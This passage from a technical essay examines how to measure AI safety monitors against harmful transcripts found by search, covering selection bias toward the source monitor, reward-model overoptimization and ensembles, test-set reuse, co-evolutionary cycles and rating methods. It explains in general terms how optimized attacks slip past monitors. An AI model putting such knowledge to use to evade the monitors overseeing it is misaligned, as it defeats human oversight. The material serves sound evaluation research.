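With β = 0.3, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), or about 1.67, which takes roughly 43 candidates. With β = 0, the gain keeps growing and stays close to the correlation model's predictions for ρ = 0.76 (1.17, 1.91 and 2.46 for the first three rows). The correlation model can therefore describe the rising part of the curve but not the fall after the peak.

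Neither n nor KL divergence is a fair measure for comparing effort across different kinds of search. Gao and colleagues also optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its results fit a different curve, d(α − β ln d). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this second curve also fits results from training methods that have no separate reward model.

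### Which disagreements make the curve turn

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the gold score then gains a fixed share of whatever the proxy score gains:

share = variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

Noise of this kind can make the share small, but more search still never lowers the gold score. Something else must explain the decline.

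If the held-out monitor's average score for candidates with a given source-monitor score always falls as that source score falls, then keeping the candidate with the lowest source score from a larger pool can only lower the held-out monitor's average score. That average can start to rise with more candidates only if the held-out monitor gives higher average scores to the candidates with the lowest source scores than to those with slightly higher source scores.

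Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because selection leads to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving them higher scores even after extra length stops helping. Similarly, a source monitor might lower its score for every reassuring explanation in a transcript, while a held-out monitor might lower its score only up to a point and then raise it if there are more.

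Rare, large errors in the source monitor can have the same effect. Suppose it wrongly gives its lowest possible score to one candidate in 1,000, for a reason unrelated to the held-out monitor's score. The monitors are otherwise as before, with ρ = 0.5 and 90% of unselected attacks caught.

| Candidates per task | Held-out detection rate, no rare errors | Held-out detection rate, rare errors |
|---|---|---|
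| 10 | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 51% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 90% |

A set of 10,000 candidates almost always includes an attack that the search monitor misses because of one of these errors, and the search selects it. The held-out monitor detects that attack as often as an ordinary one, so the detection rate returns to 90%.

The held-out monitor is the same in every row. If an evaluator gets 55% from a modest search and 90% from a much larger one, the 55% is more informative, because an attacker could still use the attacks from the smaller search. The larger search found attacks that work only on the source monitor, so the 90% doesn't show that the held-out monitor stands up well to determined attackers. Two held-out monitors could also be ranked in the wrong order just because they were tested with different amounts of search.

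Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide some of the best evidence on how soon the curve turns for detectors of similar quality. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to make 25 reward models for each task. They repeated this at three model sizes. One reward model picked the best of n answers, and the others scored its choice.

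For the largest models on a summarization task, when one reward model picked the best of n answers, the score gain under reward models from a different pretraining run was about 76% of the gain under the selecting model. This share was the same at n = 2 and n = 64. For reward models from the same pretraining run, it stayed close to 89%. In the other comparisons between pretraining runs, it fell by less than four percentage points as n grew. The correlation model therefore describes these results well up to n = 64. However, at n = 64, two reward models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best answer only 26% of the time.

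Reinforcement learning moved the answers further from the original language model's. The reward models' rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the penalty for straying from the original model was small. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates can therefore overstate how much of what a long search finds will carry over to another model.

The source model's training data also limits how much search is useful, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They repeated the proxy and gold experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in the gold score can't exceed

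σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons available for training, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the training data can't support any further gain, and more search risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

In the experiments, the highest gold score at any n did grow slowly with M. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish between them, but √M explained only 80.3%. A monitor trained on a few hundred labelled transcripts may therefore be a poor guide for a long search. The result is harder to apply to a general language model given written instructions to act as a monitor, because it has no obvious equivalent of M.

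### Several source monitors instead of one

If a long search exploits the peculiarities of one source monitor, an obvious remedy is to search against several and average their scores. The correlation model gives an idea of how much this could help. If m source monitors all have a correlation ρ with each other and with the held-out monitor, their average has a correlation with the held-out monitor of

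ρ √( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ).

For ρ = 0.5 and five sources, this is 0.65. After a search through 100 candidates, the held-out monitor catches about 34% of the attacks, compared with 51% with one source. Each additional source lowers the rate by less, and the rate never falls below about 26%. But if the five sources have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and still 0.5 with the held-out monitor, the rate falls only from 51% to 49%.

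Experiments with reward models broadly agree with this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same pretrained model five times with different random seeds and selected from up to 12,500 answers. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. Averaging the five scores prevented the gold score from declining when the labels were clean, but not when some were flipped. Two more cautious rules, using the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty when they disagreed, prevented the decline even with flipped labels. For monitors, the equivalent of using the lowest score is to judge each candidate by the highest suspicion score it gets from any source monitor.

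Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models that had different pretraining with ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. Each ensemble, and a single reward model, picked summaries out of 64 candidates. A larger reward model rated the picks above ordinary summaries 90.0% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining, and 85.3% for the single model.

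Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, but in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members gave these changes higher scores, so neither averaging the scores nor penalizing disagreement could prevent them.

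Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but tend to extrapolate similarly far from their training data. Models with the same pretraining start from the same internal representation of text. Fine-tuning with a new seed changes how a model uses that representation but can't add a distinction that pretraining never captured. Using different pretraining seeds helps more, though in these experiments the members still shared a design and preference data.

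Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three separate output layers reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one, which also reduces reward hacking. Both methods save computation by sharing most of a model, so they are unlikely to remove errors that come from pretraining.

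Attacks optimized against a varied group of monitors should also work on other detectors. The test is still not neutral, because the selection effect remains for any held-out monitor that shares pretraining with the group.

### When the held-out monitor gives feedback

A monitor is no longer held out once its scores influence the attacks, even if nobody searches against it directly. Suppose evaluators try 20 settings of their search program, each producing 200 attacks on the source monitor. They then test each set on the held-out monitor and keep the one with the lowest detection rate. If the true rate is 60% for every setting, the lowest of the 20 results will average about 53.5% by chance alone. If some settings actually work better against the held-out monitor, the rate will fall further, and the evaluators will have carried out a crude adaptive attack.

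A developer can create the opposite bias by testing 20 versions of a monitor on the same 200 attacks and reporting the best result. If each version would catch 60% of new attacks from the same source, the highest of the 20 measured catch rates will average about 66.5%.

Machine learning researchers call the developer's problem test-set reuse. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), if someone fixes k models before seeing any results on n test cases, the largest error in the models' scores is on the order of √(ln k / n). If each new model depends on earlier results, the error can be on the order of √(k/n). For 20 models and 200 cases, these expressions give about 0.12 and 0.32.

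A simple example shows how feedback can do so much damage. If many monitors guess at random, some will score above 50% on the test by luck. A majority vote among those monitors will score well above 50% on the same test but no better than chance on new cases.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that limits how much a developer learns about the test data from each evaluation. She has a working set that she can use freely and a reserve set that only a program can read. For each new version of the monitor, the program compares the detection rates on the two sets, adding random noise to the comparison. If the rates are close, it returns the rate on the working set, so she learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the rate on the reserve set with noise added. After a fixed number of such disagreements,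 it stops answering. The number of versions it can safely evaluate grows exponentially with the size of the reserve set, provided that the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for competitions in which teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule updates a team's score only when a new submission clearly beats its previous best, so small score changes due to luck reveal nothing. It worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle contest, but it does not stop a team from using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error below ε takes a number of test cases roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is now the number of accounts.

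Reusing tests has done less harm in practice than the worst case suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two image tests that researchers had reused for years, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was generally lower on the new images, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each percentage point of improvement on an old test corresponded to more than one point on its new version.

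Mania and colleagues argue that similarity between models is part of the reason. On ImageNet, one of those tests, pairs of models from a set of 66 were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When a test happens to contain unusually easy images, similar models all benefit, so trying many of them gives fewer chances for one to outscore the others by luck.

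For example, if the developer's 20 versions were unrelated and each had a true detection rate of 60%, any two would agree on 52% of attacks, and picking the best version would inflate the measured rate by about 6.5 points. If any two agreed on 85% of attacks, the inflation would be only about 3.6 points.

### A test set that someone searched for

Most of these results assume that the test cases are independent draws from one fixed population. Attacks found by a search are not sampled from the attacks that occur in deployment, and if many of them are variants of a few ideas, the effective sample size is smaller than the n in the formulas.

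One result from Dwork and colleagues needs no assumption about how the data arose. If everything a developer has learned from a test fits into k yes-or-no answers, the chance that her next conclusion is misleading is at most 2ᵏ times what it would have been on an untouched test. If that chance was originally 1 in 100,000, it is at most about 1% after ten answers. Limiting the number and precision of the answers therefore helps with searched attacks too. But the guarantee covers only rerunning the same search on the same source monitor. It doesn't extend to attacks built on another source monitor, however carefully the evaluators limit their feedback.

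The reassuring replications by Recht and colleagues carry over with the same limit. If evaluators rebuilt an attack set with the same source monitor, they would probably get the same ranking, with the source monitor again near the bottom. If they used a different source monitor, the ranking could change, as it did when Phang and colleagues filtered language tests with 18 different models.

When attacks are sampled at random, testing 20 similar versions of a monitor gives few chances to overfit to the sample, because the versions are so alike. But when attacks are found by search and one of those versions was the source monitor, that same similarity means the selection effect will lower the scores of all 20.

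## Scores from attackers and detectors improved in turn

In the examples so far, the monitors stayed the same during the search for attacks. But a developer who learns that attacks get past a monitor will usually improve it, and evaluators will then search for attacks on the improved version. Suppose this goes on for several rounds and the detection rate is 40% each time. Both sides may have improved equally, or neither may have improved. Each side may also be returning to ideas it dropped a few rounds earlier. A rising rate is also ambiguous, because the monitor may have improved or the attackers may have had less time.

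Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. Leigh Van Valen proposed the idea in 1973, after finding that the species in any given group die out at a constant rate. If species were adapting to a fixed environment, later ones should survive better. He argued instead that each species' improvements make life harder for the species around it, so none keeps an advantage for long.

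The same problem arises in evolutionary computing, where researchers improve programs or simulated robots by repeated mutation and selection. In co-evolution, they evolve two competing populations at once, and each population's score depends on how good the other is. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) calls graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless", because each point is measured against different opponents.

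### Testing every round against every other

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way around this while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. At the end of a run, they tested the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one. They plotted the results as a shaded grid, now called a CIAO plot (for "current individual versus ancestral opponent"). If a population improves steadily, it beats its oldest opponents by the widest margin and the shading changes smoothly. If the populations cycle, the grid has diagonal bands. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano later filled in the other half of the grid by also testing each individual against opponents from later generations, and called the full table a master tournament.

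Evaluators can make such a table for monitors if they keep every version of the monitor and every set of attacks. In the invented example below, evaluators build attacks 1 against monitor 1, the developer responds with monitor 2, and so on. The figures are detection rates for two possible histories, all at the same false positive rate.

| | Cycle: attacks 1 | Cycle: attacks 2 | Cycle: attacks 3 | Progress: attacks 1 | Progress: attacks 2 | Progress: attacks 3 |
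|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 40% | 10% | 90% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Monitor 2 | 90% | 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Monitor 3 | 10% | 90% | 40% | 90% | 70% | 40% |

The detection rate reported in each round is on the diagonal, and it is 40% every time in both histories. Testing each new monitor on the attacks that prompted it makes the cycle look better than real progress, because the new monitor catches 90% of those attacks in the cycle and 70% in the history with real progress. Testing monitor 3 on attacks 1 reveals the difference, because it catches 90% of them if there was progress and only 10% if there was a cycle. In the cycle, the best defence against attacks 3 is monitor 1, which the developer replaced two rounds ago.

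Two entries in such a table are comparable only if they share a monitor or a set of attacks, and entries on the diagonal share neither. Bader-Natal and Pollack make the general point about co-evolution in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*. They suggest comparing the newest population with the oldest against all the stored opponents. By this comparison, monitors 1 and 3 both average 47% over the three sets of attacks in the cycle, while the average rises from 23% to 67% in the history with progress.

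They also object to storing only the best individual of each generation, since the result then depends on the definition of "best" and doesn't show how the rest of the population is doing. This is a reason to store all the attacks from each round, not just the few that worked best.

Real tables are seldom this regular. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published plots and found smooth progress in eight, no progress in four, and an irregular patchwork, which they call tartan, in the other ten. None had regular diagonal bands. Both irregular cycles and random drift can produce the tartan pattern, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. To check that interpretation, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players. With a simple genetic encoding, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had the expected bands.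 When the cycles varied in length, the plot was tartan.

They recommend looking at what the players do as well as who wins, for example by marking each generation in which one population's best player mostly chooses rock. An evaluator could similarly read the attacks and note when a type of disguise disappears and comes back. With only three rounds, even a pattern as clean as the one in the table might be a coincidence.

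A score can also stay flat because of what researchers call disengagement. One population gets so far ahead that it beats all its opponents equally easily, so selection can no longer favor the better opponents over the worse ones. A monitor that catches 100% of attacks for five rounds may be excellent, or the search may have had no signal for improving the attacks.

### Local, historical and global progress

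*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents. Historical progress is improvement against earlier opponents as well, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including new ones.

In the cycle above, each new monitor makes local progress, because it catches 90% of the attacks in a set where its predecessor caught 40%. There is no historical progress, because the detection rate on attacks 1 rises from 40% to 90% and then falls to 10%. The other history has both local and historical progress. It remains unknown whether there is global progress, because every attack in the table came from the same contest.

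An obvious way to prevent cycles is to keep a hall of fame, an archive of past champions that each new individual must also face. For monitors, this means testing each new version on the attacks from all previous rounds. Nolfi and Floreano tried this with predator and prey robots, as Miconi and Channon discuss in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. The hall of fame made progress steadier, and newer robots were significantly better at outperforming their ancestors. But in some circumstances they lost to robots that had evolved without one.

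Simione and Nolfi think that an archive can fill up with similar opponents. Robots that do well against the archive then overfit to it, and the search settles too early on a mediocre strategy. A growing collection of old attacks carries the same risk. It can keep a monitor from forgetting how to catch those attacks, but a perfect score on it doesn't show how the monitor would do against attacks from someone else.

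Miconi and Channon's remedy is to test individuals against opponents from independent runs. They evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, which competed in pairs to get closest to a cube. Each run had two populations and lasted 500 generations. Testing every champion against every other would have taken too long, so they used only the champions from every tenth generation, which cut the work by a factor of 100.

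One run produced an early champion that could beat every sampled opponent the other population ever produced. A newer creature still replaced it by getting even closer to the cube against the other population's current champion. The other population soon evolved a strategy that beat the newcomer but would have lost to the discarded champion. A developer who always deploys the newest monitor could likewise discard an older one that works against more attacks.

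They then tested champions from two runs against the 150 sampled champions of the three other populations. Two creatures from one population beat nearly all of them. Several others from that population had also beaten every opponent in their own run but did much worse against outsiders. Some champions from the second run had perfect records in their own run too, but they did worse against outsiders than the corresponding population from the first run, in which no creature had a perfect record. Neither run's own table would have revealed these differences. The comparison covers only four populations, so it doesn't show how often results from within a run are misleading.

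Simione and Nolfi later built this kind of check into the evolutionary algorithm. They kept 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase, 10 individuals from one side evolved for 100 generations against 10 selected opponents. The program then ranked the 10 evolved individuals together with the original 80 by their results against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80. This removed individuals that had improved against their 10 training opponents but had become worse against the others.

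They ran this algorithm five times for 150,000 generations. To measure global progress, they tested robots from different generations against opponents from the final one. Predators kept improving by this measure until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. They found neither historical nor global progress with an ordinary algorithm that had no such filter.

The successful runs also show that scores against current opponents can be misleading. The predators got better over the course of evolution, but their score against the prey of their own time fell. The final predators scored about 0.25 against the final prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000.

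These final opponents were new to the earlier robots, but they came from the same experiment, so this is a weaker test of global progress than one across independent runs. Simione and Nolfi also compared different algorithms, and predators caught prey from the ordinary algorithm significantly more easily than prey from the filtered one. Results against the 70 opponents outside the training group determined which robots survived. If a developer copies this method and uses a set of attacks to choose which version of a monitor to keep, the final score on those same attacks will be biased.

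### Language models that evolve competing programs

Recent experiments repeat some of this work with language models in place of random mutation. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs written to crash each other share the memory of a simulated computer. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the programs, and a search kept the versions that did best in the simulator.

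The first experiment consisted of a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Searching against one opponent thus produced specialized programs, and searching against one monitor may similarly produce attacks that fail against others.

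In Kumar and colleagues' second experiment, each round's search had to beat champions from earlier rounds. They ran this from 96 different starting programs and tested the champions on 317 human-written programs that the champions had not faced. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these programs, whether the search faced only the latest champion or up to ten of them. Facing ten instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions by 77%.

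The longer history therefore prevented cycles, as a hall of fame is meant to, but progress against outsiders didn't depend on it. This isn't a clean comparison of evolution with and without memory, because every search started from all the previous champions, even when it had to beat only the latest one.

Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. If monitors and attacks also grew more alike in behavior, testing across separate runs would become a less independent check as the rounds went on.

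In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models wrote programs that competed in six games, including Core War. Each tournament matched two models over 15 rounds, and both could edit their code between rounds. Since one model's win is the other's loss, the average win rate across all the models is 50% in every round, apart from draws, however much their programs improve.

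Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, winning 69.9% of its tournaments, but it didn't win a single round against a program by an expert human. These models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can score high within a group of competitors and still score zero against an outsider. Yang and colleagues therefore added ladders of fixed human-written programs, including 264 for Core War. A model's position on such a ladder doesn't depend on which other models are competing. None of the models they report completed a ladder.

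Results from successive rounds were also far from independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those right after a loss. Part of this drop is expected, because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again. Yang and colleagues think that models are also bad at changing a strategy that has failed. Whatever the cause, 15 rounds of one contest provide much less information than 15 separate contests.

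### A number for overfitting to a partner

Testing across independent runs also makes it possible to express overfitting as a single number. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their version joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of players by reinforcement learning, repeating the training several times with only the random seed changed. They then paired each first player with each second player and recorded the total reward the two earned, averaged over 100 games. Players trained together are on the diagonal of the resulting table. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average everywhere else, the proportional loss is

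(D − O) / D.

One of the games was laser tag, in which a player earns a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points, while pairs of players from separate training runs earned 20.03, or 34.2% less. All the players had learned the same game in the same way, so the drop came from playing with an unfamiliar partner. On two larger maps, where players could see less of their surroundings, the drops were 62.5% and 71.7%.

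Two other games showed almost no loss. The loss was 0.3% in a game where players collected apples, and 2.2% in one where both players earned a point once both had reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games don't require coordination, so the choice of partner matters little. A small loss may therefore mean that players have learned general skills, or only that they hardly affect each other.

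Training against a mixture of other players, including less advanced ones, reduced the loss in laser tag to between 5.5% and 15.0%. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together earned 28.20 points, slightly less than before, while pairs from separate runs earned 26.63, far more than before.

The measure carries over only partly to monitors and attackers. In laser tag, one player's point doesn't lower the other's score, so two players who are used to each other can develop habits that raise both their scores. A monitor and an attacker can't both gain in this way. If the monitor earns a point for each attack it flags and the attacker earns a point for each attack the monitor misses, their total is always one point per attack. D then equals O, and the loss is zero however badly either side has overfitted.

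Lanctot and colleagues give a general version of the measure that keeps a separate table for each player. For monitors, the result depends on whether the monitor or the attacks were revised last. Suppose several teams each develop a monitor and attacks in turn, and every monitor flags 55% of the attacks from other teams. If each team revised its monitor last, a monitor might flag 90% of its own team's attacks. Its loss is then (90 − 55)/90, or 39%, which points to overfitting by the monitor. If the attacks were revised last, the monitor might flag only 10% of its own team's attacks. Its loss is then −450%, because it does much better against other teams' attacks. The attackers' success rate falls from 90% against their own team's monitor to 45% against the others, a loss of 50%, which points to overfitting by the attackers.

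The monitor performs equally well against outside attackers in both cases. It scores 90% against its own team's attacks in one case and 10% in the other only because the contest stopped at different points.

### Rankings that copies cannot change

After several rounds, an evaluator may have dozens of attack sets, many of them slight variants of one idea. A plain average gives that idea more weight each time someone adds another variant. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes an alternative called Nash averaging.

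The method treats the evaluation as a game between two imaginary players. One picks a mixture of monitors to maximize the detection rate, and the other picks a mixture of attack sets to minimize it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each monitor's score is its average detection rate across the attack sets, weighted by the attack player's equilibrium mixture.

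Suppose monitor P catches 80% of attack set X and 40% of set Y, while monitor Q catches 50% of X and 60% of Y.

| | Plain average | Average with three copies of X | Average with three copies of Y | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor P | 60% | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| Monitor Q | 55% | 52.5% | 57.5% | 56% |

If the attack player puts a weight w on X, P's rate is 40 + 40w and Q's is 60 − 10w. They are equal at w = 0.4, where both monitors catch 56%. At any other weight, the other player could catch more than 56% by choosing P if w is higher or Q if w is lower. If X appears three times, the attack player divides the same 40% among the three copies and the scores stay the same, a property called clone invariance.

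For direct contests between agents, Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same idea to the logarithm of the odds that one agent beats another. In their example, A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. Adding a second copy of C gives B the highest plain average, because B now nearly always beats two opponents, but Nash averaging still rates all the agents equally.

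Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The best agents of the time had seemed better than a human player, but the human tied with them under Nash averaging. The researchers infer that the collection contained too many games that suited the agents.

The method has serious drawbacks for monitors, the first being that it depends on the quality of the data. Suppose rewriting has removed the harm from every transcript in a third set, Z, and that P flags 1% of them while Q flags 2%. The attack player will put all its weight on Z, because those transcripts get past the monitors most often. Q then beats P by 2% to 1% because it raises more false alarms. In a plain average, Z would have counted for only a third of the result.

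Small changes in the data can also cause large jumps in scores. In another of the paper's examples, the equilibrium is an even mixture of two agents. A third agent beats one of them and loses to the other, so its score is equivalent to even odds. After a tiny change in the results, the equilibrium consists only of the agent that beats the third agent, and the third agent's score falls to the equivalent of an 18% chance of winning. This could happen in practice, because nearly identical attack sets will always differ a little through sampling error.

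Nash averaging also prevents the user from choosing the weights, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who knows that attacks like those in X are much more likely than those in Y may reasonably prefer monitor P, but the tie at 56% hides P's advantage for her.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, raise two further objections. Nash averaging works only for two players with exactly opposed interests, and it judges models by the tasks that are hardest for them. Their own method is clone invariant for any number of players, whether or not their interests conflict. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution σ over everyone's choices together. Under σ, no player can expect to gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. The rating of a choice a′ is what its player would gain on average by always making that choice while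 the other players' choices b still follow σ:

r(a′) = average over σ of [ G(a′, b) − G(a, b) ],

where a is the player's own choice under σ and G is that player's payoff. The rating is therefore never above zero. Several equilibria may exist, so the method looks for one in which the largest of these gains is as small as possible, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats the procedure for the rest. Marris and colleagues prove that this gives one set of ratings and that adding an exact copy of any choice leaves the ratings unchanged.

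One method rates language models through a game with three players. Two players each pick a model, and their payoff is the difference between the two models' scores on a task. The third player picks the task, and its payoff is the size of that difference, which favors tasks that separate the models over tasks that all of them fail. On results from August 2024 for 18 groups of tasks, four models from four companies tied for first place, each with its own strengths.

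For monitors, this would reduce the problem with set Z, because a set on which the monitors score 1% and 2% gives the third player almost no reward. But favouring sets that separate monitors creates a different problem. If evaluators built a set using one monitor's feedback, that monitor may catch 0% of it while equally good monitors catch 50%. Few sets would separate the monitors more, so the third player would favour this one, and the selection effect would appear in the ratings as a real difference in quality. Clone invariance wouldn't prevent this, because it removes only the influence of copies. The evaluators would also need sets built against the other monitors, which would give them a matrix of scores for each pair of source monitor and scored monitor.

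## Test designs that separate strength from dissimilarity

A monitor's score on searched attacks depends both on how good the monitor is and on how little it resembles the source monitor. Evaluators can't separate these two effects with only one source, but they can start to by using every monitor as a source in turn and having every monitor score every set of attacks.

This example uses three new monitors, again called A, B and C. A and B run on the same language model, and C runs on another company's. The evaluators pick 200 harmful tasks and run the same search against each monitor, with the same number of candidates per task. For each task they keep the lowest-scoring attack, even if the source monitor still flags it. If they kept only misses, every monitor would score about 0% on its own set, whatever its quality. The false positive rate is 1% throughout, and the table gives the detection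 rates.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks built on A | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| Attacks built on B | 50% | 25% | 82% |
| Attacks built on C | 70% | 72% | 40% |

An evaluator who had only the attacks built on A would think B was far better than A, by 45% to 20%, while one who had only the attacks built on B would think A was far better, by 50% to 25%.

One correction is to leave each monitor's own attacks out of its average. The averages are then 60% for A, 58.5% for B and 81% for C, so A and B are about level. But 81% overstates C's strength, because neither of the other sources resembles C, while half of A's average comes from attacks built on its close relative B. Suppose there were a fourth source, D, that ran on C's language model, and that C caught 45% of D's attacks, A 70% and B 72%. The averages would become 63% for A, 63% for B and 69% for C. C's lead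 would shrink from about 21 points to 6, although none of the monitors had changed. Clone-invariant ratings would not fix this, because A and B are related but not identical.

The rates on the diagonal (20%, 25% and 40%) are a fairer comparison. Each monitor faces attacks built with its own feedback and the same search effort, so none benefits from being unlike the monitor the attacks were optimized against. C still has the highest rate, and A and B are close. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring how hard a test is with the model that helped to make it. That advice is sound when only one of the models being compared helped to make the test, but here each monitor is tested on attacks it helped to make.

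Equal effort doesn't guarantee equally good attacks, since a search can get stuck on one monitor and not on another. The columns offer a partial check. A monitor normally catches transferred attacks at least as often as attacks optimized directly against it, so the direct attacks should give the lowest catch rate in its column, as they do here. If C caught 40% of the attacks optimized against it but only 30% of those optimized against B, the search on C would be suspect.

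The question-writing experiment by Bartolo and colleagues shows why it matters to keep the failed attempts. Retrained copies of each model were tested on the questions that had beaten the original, and those scores make BERT look better than the stronger RoBERTa. The share of attempts that succeeded puts the models in the expected order, with writers beating BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%.

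### Strength, difficulty and similarity

A statistical model makes the reasoning explicit. Let p_ij be the share of attacks built on monitor i that monitor j flags, and let L_ij be the log odds, ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)), which are 0 when the rate is 50%. The model is

L_ij = θ_j − β_i − γ s_ij.

Here θ_j is the strength of the scored monitor and β_i is the general difficulty of the attacks from source i. The similarity s_ij runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when a monitor scores attacks that were optimized against it. The constant γ is the penalty for complete similarity.

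The first two terms are close to what *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends for AI evaluations in general. This report for the American standards agency NIST estimates the abilities of 22 language models together with the difficulty of the questions. Attacks built with a monitor's feedback also need the third term.

If A is as similar to C as C is to A, the similarity terms cancel in this sum:

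θ_C − θ_A = ½ [ (L_AC − L_CA) + (L_CC − L_AA) ].

For the table, it gives C a lead over A of ½ [(1.39 − 0.85) + (−0.41 + 1.39)], or 0.76 in log-odds. The same calculation puts B ahead of A by only 0.04. On attacks equally unlike A and C, where A caught 60%, C would therefore catch about 76%, somewhat less than the 81% in the simple averages. If the 200 attacks from each source were independent, the standard error of these differences would be about 0.16, so C's lead would be clear and A and B would be indistinguishable.

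The diagonal measures something slightly different from θ, because a monitor's rate on attacks optimized against it also depends on how difficult those attacks are. This makes the diagonal appropriate for estimating how each monitor would do against an attacker who has its feedback, but less appropriate for predicting results against attacks from other sources.

Three monitors allow only one check of the model. The table has nine rates. Strengths and difficulties use five degrees of freedom (not six, because adding the same amount to every strength and every difficulty leaves the predicted rates unchanged), and the three pairwise similarities use three more. The remaining one is used to check that L_AB + L_BC + L_CA equals L_BA + L_CB + L_AC. The sums are 2.16 and 2.33, close enough for samples of this size. Two monitors would allow no checks, and five would allow six.

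The assumption of symmetry may be wrong. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks can transfer much better in one direction than in the other, because some targets are more vulnerable. Allowing for this would require a separate γ for each monitor, and nine rates aren't enough to estimate them all. Evaluators could instead measure similarity separately, by counting shared misses on attacks chosen without any monitor's feedback. They would then need to estimate only one γ from the table.

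A blind spot that all the monitors share is indistinguishable from an attack that is simply hard, because raising every similarity penalty and lowering every β by the same amount leaves the predicted rates unchanged. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not solve this problem.

We can also learn very little from three sources about how much results vary from source to source. Keller and colleagues distinguish accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider population. For monitors, the wider population could be further attacks from A, B and C, or attacks from untried sources. The table supports conclusions about further attacks from A, B and C much better than conclusions about attacks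 from untried sources.

### Fresh scores and blind checks

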